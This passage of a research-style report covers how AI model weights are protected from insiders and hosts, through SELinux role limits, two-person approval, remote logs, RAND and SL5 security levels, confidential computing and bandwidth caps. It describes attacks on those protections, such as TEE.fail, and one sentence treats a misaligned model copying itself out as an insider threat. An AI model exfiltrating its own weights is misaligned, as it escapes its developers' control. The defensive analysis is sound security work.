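The people who built these roles never claimed that the roles would stop a determined insider. One developer wanted to promise a customer that an operator who could add users "CANNOT" disable SELinux. Smalley (2005), in *I am attempting to add a secadm_r*, replied that the word was too strong because the operator could probably still take over something the security administrator relies on, and that separating the roles mostly made mistakes less likely.

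Installing software is the clearest example. Weidner (2006) pointed out in the same discussion that a package can replace the kernel, the `newrole` program or glibc, the library that nearly every program uses. If the system administrator installs an altered glibc, its code also runs with the rights of `secadm_t` when the security administrator logs in. A package can also exploit the path patterns by installing its own program at a privileged program's path, which gives the file the privileged type. When a developer raised this, Smalley agreed in *how does rpm work under Selinux* that Red Hat's package manager was "effectively unrestricted" at the time.

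In *Is arbitrary access to rpm_t by sysadm_r a security problem*, Coker suggested running the package manager in different domains depending on who had signed the package. One program would check the signature and another would install the package. An operator could then install the vendor's updates with full rights, but his own packages only with limited rights. Coker called these "wild ideas", but something like them seems necessary if an untrusted person is to install software at all.

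Managing accounts is nearly as dangerous. If the system administrator can reset passwords, he can reset the security administrator's and log in as her, much as a visitor to the Play Machine changed Coker's password. Her login should therefore depend on something outside the server, such as a hardware token that a separate system checks.

The split also fails on a stock server if the system administrator can restart it, because they can choose boot options that turn SELinux off. If the owner has signed the boot options and tied the disk key to them, a restart causes an outage but brings back the same policy.

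Smalley (2006), in *Latest diffs in policy*, thought that full separation would mean forbidding a system administrator almost everything, making him "just an operator". Walsh, quoted in *Adoption to Ref-Policy sysadm_t*, gave a user similar advice in 2014 and did not believe SELinux could stop an evil administrator. They were probably right about general-purpose machines.

A model server does one job, though, so its owner may be happy with what Smalley objected to, someone who is just an operator. If the system is a read-only verified image, nobody installs packages on the running server. Another team builds each new image, and the operator restarts services, replaces broken parts and monitors temperatures.

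### Two signatures for every change

The people who build and sign the image now have the power that the operator has lost. The owner can reduce the risk by requiring two of them to approve each image. SELinux can't express this by itself, because it judges one process at a time and a process has only one SELinux user. A program could collect two approvals on the server before loading a policy, but anyone who could replace that program could skip the check. It is better to put the check in a signing service on another machine, which signs an image only after two people have approved it. (The SL5 draft has a two-person rule too.)

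Suppose 20 people can sign images and each has, independently, a 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights. If one signature is enough, the chance that at least one of them is a thief is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

If the service requires two signatures, a theft needs at least two thieves, and the chance falls to

$$1 - 0.99^{20} - 20 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{19} \approx 1.7\%$$

The 1% figure is invented, and real people are not independent. Two colleagues may share a grievance, or the same foreign intelligence service may pressure both. But two thieves on a staff of 20 would have to find each other, which is risky for both.

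A bigger weakness is that the second person may approve without looking. An image contains thousands of compiled files that nobody can read, so a useful review covers the source code and the changes since the last version. The reviewer can then build the image independently and compare hashes. If the hashes differ, the signed image may contain something that wasn't in the source.

The rule also has to cover the other powers on this list, or a thief will choose the one that needs only one person. For example, the owner can split the disk's recovery key into two parts, each useless alone, and give them to different people. The rule should cover emergency access too, since an operator can often create an emergency.

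### Logs on another machine

Weidner recommended sending the audit log in real time to a separate machine that the system administrator can't access. Root on the server can usually delete local logs, and even under the three-role split the audit administrator can. Neither can delete records that have already reached the other machine.

Linux can log a switch to permissive mode, a policy load and a changed boolean, so each of these should appear in the remote log. Successful reads of the weights will appear only if someone has added an audit rule for them. An operator who knows about the log may first stop the audit service or cut the network connection. Either leaves a gap, so the log machine should raise an alarm when records stop arriving. Restarts also cause gaps, and machines on a busy cluster restart often, so it helps to compare each restart with a list of planned maintenance.

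A log can record the theft of the weights but can't prevent it. At 10 gigabits per second, the 200-gigabyte file takes less than three minutes to copy, and few security teams respond that fast. The log mainly deters employees who expect to be identified and punished. It deters an outsider with a stolen administrator's password much less, because the records will implicate the administrator. An alarm would give someone time to stop the copying if it were combined with a cap on outgoing traffic, which could stretch the copying to days.

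### Who can replace the kernel or its policy

The table sets each power against the controls that limit it. No single control covers more than a few rows.

| Operator's power | Main controls | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to permissive mode or load a policy | `secure_mode_policyload`, separate security administrator | Relabelling, restarts |
| Load code into the kernel or read its memory | Lockdown, signed modules | Kernel flaws, flawed signed drivers, signing keys kept on the server |
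| Boot another kernel or change the boot options | Secure Boot with a signed boot file | Old signed kernels, access to firmware settings |
| Replace installed programs | Read-only verified image, IMA appraisal | Page-cache flaws, whoever signs the image |
| Remove the disk or boot from another one | Disk key tied to a measured boot | Recovery keys, attacks on a running machine |
| Control the hypervisor | None inside the guest | All of the guest's memory |
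| Sign a new image | Two-person approval, remote logs | Collusion, careless review |

The kernel can restrict any root user except one who can replace the kernel or its policy. An operator's root account doesn't have to include that power, but somebody always has it. Corbet makes the same point about Secure Boot, which guarantees that a machine runs the software its owner intended, where "owner" means whoever holds the signing key that the firmware recognises. On a developer's own server, that could be two engineers in a release team. On a rented virtual machine, the hosting company controls the hypervisor and can read the weights from memory no matter who holds the signing key.

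## Confidential computing and the SL5 draft: protecting weights from the host itself

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights even from someone who controls the hypervisor. The hardware encrypts a workload's memory, so the software beneath the workload can read only encrypted data.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends confidential computing for weights that leading state hackers might want. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, security firms and government. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop.

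| Level | Attackers that a system can probably stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output rate |
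| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network |

From SL4 upwards, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* advises against trusting software or general-purpose hardware at the points on which security depends. It calls for four independent layers of security at SL4 and eight at SL5. An SELinux policy could be one of these layers, but the weights should stay safe if it fails.

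The levels summarise expert opinion, and nobody has measured how well they work. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. But RAND said in a press release that May that it was feasible within a year. The researchers thought SL5 was impossible at the time.

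### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that began work in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach the fifth level by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from March 2026, is a preliminary draft with a list of open questions. It covers only measures that need years of planning, such as new buildings and chips. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, with a note that being listed does not mean endorsing the whole document.

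The SL5 draft describes an adversary comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The full $1 billion is about 800 times the cost of OpenAI's October search for kernel flaws.

The Task Force proposes a network with no outside connections for developing, training and internally using the most capable models. Inside it, the weights stay in smaller isolated zones called Weight Enclaves:

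- Each enclave occupies a single building, and no network link joins one enclave directly to another.
- Only approved code runs there, after testing and signing.
- Nobody may use an interactive coding environment in an enclave. Experiments that AI models write and run take place on confined machines elsewhere in the network.
- Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one must be a weight custodian with the highest level of vetting.
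- The accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) must be able to deny the host access to their memory, even when the host's root user asks.

The ban on interactive coding would close a gap in the single-server policy, where researchers could use the trainer's access to the weights by changing its code. It would also slow down training, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings). All three need the weights, so researchers would have to wait for testing and a signature before trying a new line of code. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that hinder research in this way.

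The Task Force also counts a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat. It expects many of the same defences to help, but this version of the draft has none designed specifically for that case.

### How a protected guest gets the weights

Encryption can protect the weights on disk and on the network, but the inference program must decrypt them before using them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes confidential computing as a way to protect the weights while they are in use. The workload runs in a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two widely available versions, can isolate a whole virtual machine.

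Suppose a developer wants to run the inference program on a rented server. The weights are stored encrypted on the server's disk, and the decryption key $K$ is on a key server in the developer's own building.

1. The host starts a protected virtual machine. The processor hashes the software that the host loads into it, which gives a measurement $m$. It encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the host's software cannot read.
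2. The guest creates a pair of keys, one public ($pk$) and one private, and asks the key server for the weights. The key server replies with a random number $n$.
3. The guest requests an attestation report. The processor's trusted components sign the measurement, the firmware version $v$, the random number and a hash of the guest's public key:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}(m, v, n, H(pk))$$

4. The key server checks that the signing key $sk$ belongs to a genuine processor, that $m$ and $v$ are on its approved list, and that $n$ is the number it just sent. The last check stops the host from reusing an old report.
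5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts $K$ with $pk$ and sends it. The host passes the message along but cannot open it, because the private key exists only in the guest's encrypted memory.
6. The guest decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. If the model needs a GPU, the guest first checks a similar report from the GPU, then sends the weights over an encrypted channel into GPU memory that the host cannot read.

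A TPM also ties a key to the software that booted, but once the data is decrypted, whoever later controls the kernel can normally read it. Confidential computing is designed to protect the data even if the host's kernel is hostile from the start.

The host still has to allocate memory among its guests, so it must manage memory that it can't read. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to do this on a phone. ARM processors can translate each memory address in two stages. The kernel controls the table for the first stage, and a small monitor beneath the kernel controls the table for the second. When a page holds weights, the monitor removes it from the second table. Any attempt by the kernel to read the page then fails, but the kernel can still request the page back when memory runs short. The monitor also blocks devices from reading these pages directly.

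This design protects the weights from someone who takes over the kernel after it starts, an attacker SELinux can't stop. It is also much faster than a simple design using ARM's older isolation scheme, which needs one unbroken stretch of memory. On Wu and colleagues' test board, finding 8 gigabytes of unbroken memory took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for ordinary memory. Their prototype produced the first piece of an answer about ten times sooner, on average, than the simple design, and other applications kept 97.2% of their normal speed. The design assumes that the monitor has no flaws. Wu and colleagues leave physical attacks out of scope, along with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing.

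### What the host's operator loses and keeps

| Power of root on the host | Ordinary guest | Protected guest |
|---|---|---|
| Read the guest's memory through the hypervisor | Gets the weights | Gets encrypted data |
| Copy the guest's disk | Gets the weights, unless the guest encrypts them | Gets encrypted data |
| Start an altered guest | Can get the weights | The measurement changes, so the key server sends no key |
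| Stop the guest or cut its network | Possible | Possible |
| Send malformed data to the guest | Possible | Possible |
| Observe timing and traffic | Possible | Possible, with some countermeasures |
| Attach equipment to the memory | Possible | Possible |

Confidential computing doesn't restrict an administrator of the guest. If the approved image lets an administrator log in as root with no SELinux restrictions, that person can read the weights after the guest decrypts them. The attestation report will still be correct, because it only identifies the software that started and doesn't show whether that software is safe. The image should therefore provide no way to log in.

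Anyone who can change the key server's list of approved measurements can now cause the weights to be released. A thief with that access can approve a guest that copies the weights out, so changes to the list need two-person approval as much as changes to a signed system image do.

### TEE.fail and other attacks

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed that someone with physical access could defeat the protection cheaply. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and the memory and records the data passing between them. SecurityWeek reports that they soldered it to the memory module and published the schematics. Its ordinary electronic parts cost less than $1,000, and the researchers say a hobbyist could build the device with second-hand equipment.

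The attack exploits repetition in the encrypted memory without breaking the encryption. These processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted block, and someone who watches the blocks can tell when a value repeats. If a program writes one of two values depending on a bit of a secret key, the pattern of repeats can reveal that bit, and the attacker can go on to the next. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature stops the host's software from reading the encrypted blocks, but the interposer gets them from the wires.

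The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that they extracted keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. For model weights, losing an attestation key is worse than losing one guest's data. A thief with the attestation key can sign a report containing an approved measurement and his own public key. The key server then sends him $K$, and he can decrypt the file on the rented disk without running a protected guest. The researchers also used extracted keys to pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running the workload without protection.

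If the reports identify the processors that produced them, a developer could reduce this danger by having the key server accept reports only from listed processors. A key stolen from another machine would then be useless. This doesn't help if the thief can open one of the listed servers, and on rented machines the hosting company can open all of them. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page describes the purpose of these systems as protecting users who lose control of their data to remote servers, so it is hard to justify leaving physical access by the server's owner out of the threat model.

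AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the TEE.fail attack worked but announces no plan to fix it, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Two similar attacks that came shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which the newest servers use, so buying new machines does not solve the problem.

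Some attacks do not require modifying the hardware. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on SEV-SNP's protection against tampering, and HyperTheft, which in 2024 extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD's processors used an insecure hash when checking the signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, so an attacker could load malicious microcode beneath a protected guest. Manufacturers can often fix flaws like this with an update, and a key server can then withhold keys from machines that still run the old firmware. Neither step helps against TEE.fail, which worked on updated machines.

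Confidential computing protects well against a remote attacker with root on the host, but much less well against someone who can open the case. The SL5 draft therefore combines it with guarded buildings where at least two vetted people must always be present.

### Accelerators that exclude the processor

TEE.fail could undermine the GPU's protection because, according to the SL5 Task Force, memory isolation and code checking on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the processor's protected environment. The Task Force also says that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. It wants accelerators to control their own isolation instead, store their own keys, accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and encrypt the data that passes between chips. Before decrypting incoming weights, the accelerator would cut off the host's access to the relevant memory, and it would encrypt any results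 before restoring access.

Signing each program that runs on an accelerator does not fully protect the weights, because a compromised host may still be able to choose the order in which signed programs run. For example, one program might copy an array and another might send an array to the host as output. Both are harmless in normal use, but a host that runs them one after the other on the weights gets a copy of the model. The Task Force calls this a composition attack and reports that current accelerators have no mechanism against it.

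The draft offers two possible answers. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, doesn't require the owner to trust the processor. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks that tasks run in an approved sequence. The other answer is to merge many small operations into a few large programs and verify that no program, alone or combined with others, can leak the weights. A developer could do this without waiting for a chip maker, but would have to do much of the engineering itself.

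The Task Force lists as an open question whether either approach can support everything researchers do. Serving a finished model repeats the same operations, so an approved sequence seems realistic, but interpretability work changes from one experiment to the next. Another open question it lists is whether suitable accelerators will exist in time. Security features have to be in a chip's design before manufacturing begins, so buyers need to ask for them years before the chip goes on sale.

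### The secure weight module

In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues proposed going further with a secure weight module (SWM), a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computation on them. RAND researchers had suggested something similar in 2024. Two of them, Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, also worked on the 2026 paper, so the paper is not fully independent support for the idea.

The SWM's hardware would perform only the operations that a model needs to answer requests, with no operating system, hypervisor or general-purpose instructions. One part of its memory would hold the weights, which could be written only once, and another would hold requests and intermediate results. Fixed connections between the two parts would let the device compute with the weights but never copy them into the second part. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the device did anything beyond its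 permitted operations.

This design comes much closer than the Linux kernel does to meeting Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to test completely. Gekker and colleagues point out that even the best confidential computing depends on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights. A device with one narrow job is a much better candidate for a mathematical proof of its security properties.

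Nobody has built such a module, and Gekker and colleagues think the full version is several years from production. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing protection against physical attacks by states, and want the security features to reduce performance by less than about 10%. The proposed chip handles only inference, so the weights would still need other protection during training. Whoever controls the chip's keys and firmware updates would also have much of the power that a policy administrator has on a server.

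The answers can leak information too. An attacker who collects enough of them can train another model to imitate the original (distillation). The device could return only the most likely words instead of every word's probability, or add a little noise, but Gekker and colleagues consider designing a safe interface an open research problem.

### One terabyte at one megabit per second

A thief who gets past all of these protections still has to get the weights out of the building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires hardware to enforce its cap on outgoing bandwidth. A limit in the server's kernel would be cheaper, but an attacker who controls the kernel could remove it. A separate device with a fixed maximum speed keeps limiting the transfer even when nobody has noticed the attack.

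Weights are unusually suitable for this defence because they are so large. For a file of $S$ bytes and a link that carries $r$ bits per second, the time to send it is

$$t = \frac{8S}{r}$$

Sending one terabyte over a one-megabit-per-second link takes $8 \times 10^{12} / 10^6 = 8{,}000{,}000$ seconds, or about 93 days. If each token takes four bytes, the same link can carry about 31,000 tokens per second, which could be plenty for a research team.

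Ninety-three days may not be long enough. RAND's researchers write that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. A thief willing to accept a slightly worse copy could also store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which would cut the time to about 23 days. Making the theft of the full terabyte take ten years would require a limit of about 25 kilobits per second, or some 800 pieces of text per second. The Task Force has not set a figure, and says each organisation should choose one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

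A low limit is more practical if less data has to leave, so the draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, or moving data-heavy programs into the enclave. Training one model across several sites could be impossible, because the sites normally exchange updates constantly and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. The Task Force speculates that some kinds of training might work with a daily exchange of disks.

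RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They may have had different systems in mind. A limit can work well for a model that a company uses only for its own research, which is the main case in the SL5 draft. It is much harder to apply to a model with millions of customers, because sending them answers requires a fast connection that could also carry the weights out.

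Small secrets can escape under any workable limit. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the five security levels to the ideas behind a model, which an employee may be able to pass on in a short conversation.

### SELinux inside a protected guest

Confidential computing keeps the host out of a protected guest's memory but doesn't separate the guest's programs from one another. The guest usually runs an ordinary Linux kernel, which can enforce an SELinux policy on those programs. If the gateway and the inference program share a guest, they still need the rules from the single-server policy. A hijacked inference program can still hide weights in its answers.

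Attestation can make the policy more trustworthy. If the developer puts the policy in a read-only verified image and the measurement covers that image's final hash, any change to the policy also changes the measurement. If an operator then adds a rule that lets the backup program read `weights_t`, the key server won't send the key the next time the guest starts, and the backup program will find only an encrypted file. Lustre also checks its clients' policies, but a hostile root user can fake the result. With attestation, the processor signs the measurement, so the operator would need a stolen attestation key to forge it.

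The measurement records the guest's state at startup. A root user inside the guest could later load a different policy without changing the report that the key server has already accepted. The image therefore has to turn on `secure_mode_policyload` and lockdown before the guest requests the key.

SELinux is also not enough on its own against the host, which supplies the guest's disk. A hostile host could edit the labels stored there and give the weights a type that every program may read. Encryption alone may not prevent this, because it hides data without necessarily detecting changes. The guest has to verify the disk's contents, including the labels. The host can also attack the guest's kernel by sending malformed data to its device drivers.

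The safest arrangement is to run the gateway, the logging tools and everything else that doesn't need the weights in other guests. The protected guest then has few programs for SELinux to separate. SELinux is still useful there, mainly for blocking the inference program's access to parts of the kernel that it doesn't need, as Debian's policy did with the sockets that Copy Fail used.

The SL5 draft doesn't mention SELinux or mandatory access control in general, but this is weak evidence that it treats kernel rules as unimportant. The draft covers only measures with long lead times, with the rest planned for later addition from existing government standards, and a company can write an SELinux policy far faster than it can obtain a new chip.

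### What the laboratories say they use

The leading AI companies have publicly supported confidential computing. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to accelerators, that Anthropic has co-written a white paper on confidential inference, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. They also describe OpenAI's work with Microsoft and Anthropic's work with Amazon to bring the technology into production.

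These statements show that the companies want the technology, but not how much of their work it protects today. The hardware is available. According to Unmitigated Risk, NVIDIA's H100 brought confidential computing to GPUs in 2023, and Google announced protected cluster machines with these GPUs in May 2025. Yet Gekker and colleagues see a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems in 2026. Companies have trouble managing keys at scale, monitoring a workload they can't look into, and investigating incidents inside it. Most current projects protect inference, while training, which handles both the weights and the training data, has received less attention. RAND's estimate that companies could adopt the technology within a year now looks too optimistic.

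Written commitments don't show what companies do in practice either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria, which covered much more than security. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. Stelling and colleagues also caution that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents suggest.

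Gekker and colleagues do not mention SELinux or any other mandatory access control in their summary of the three laboratories' positions. The laboratories may well use it, since many Linux systems include it by default and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences. To judge a laboratory's use of kernel rules, an outsider would need to know which domains can read the weights and who can change the policy.
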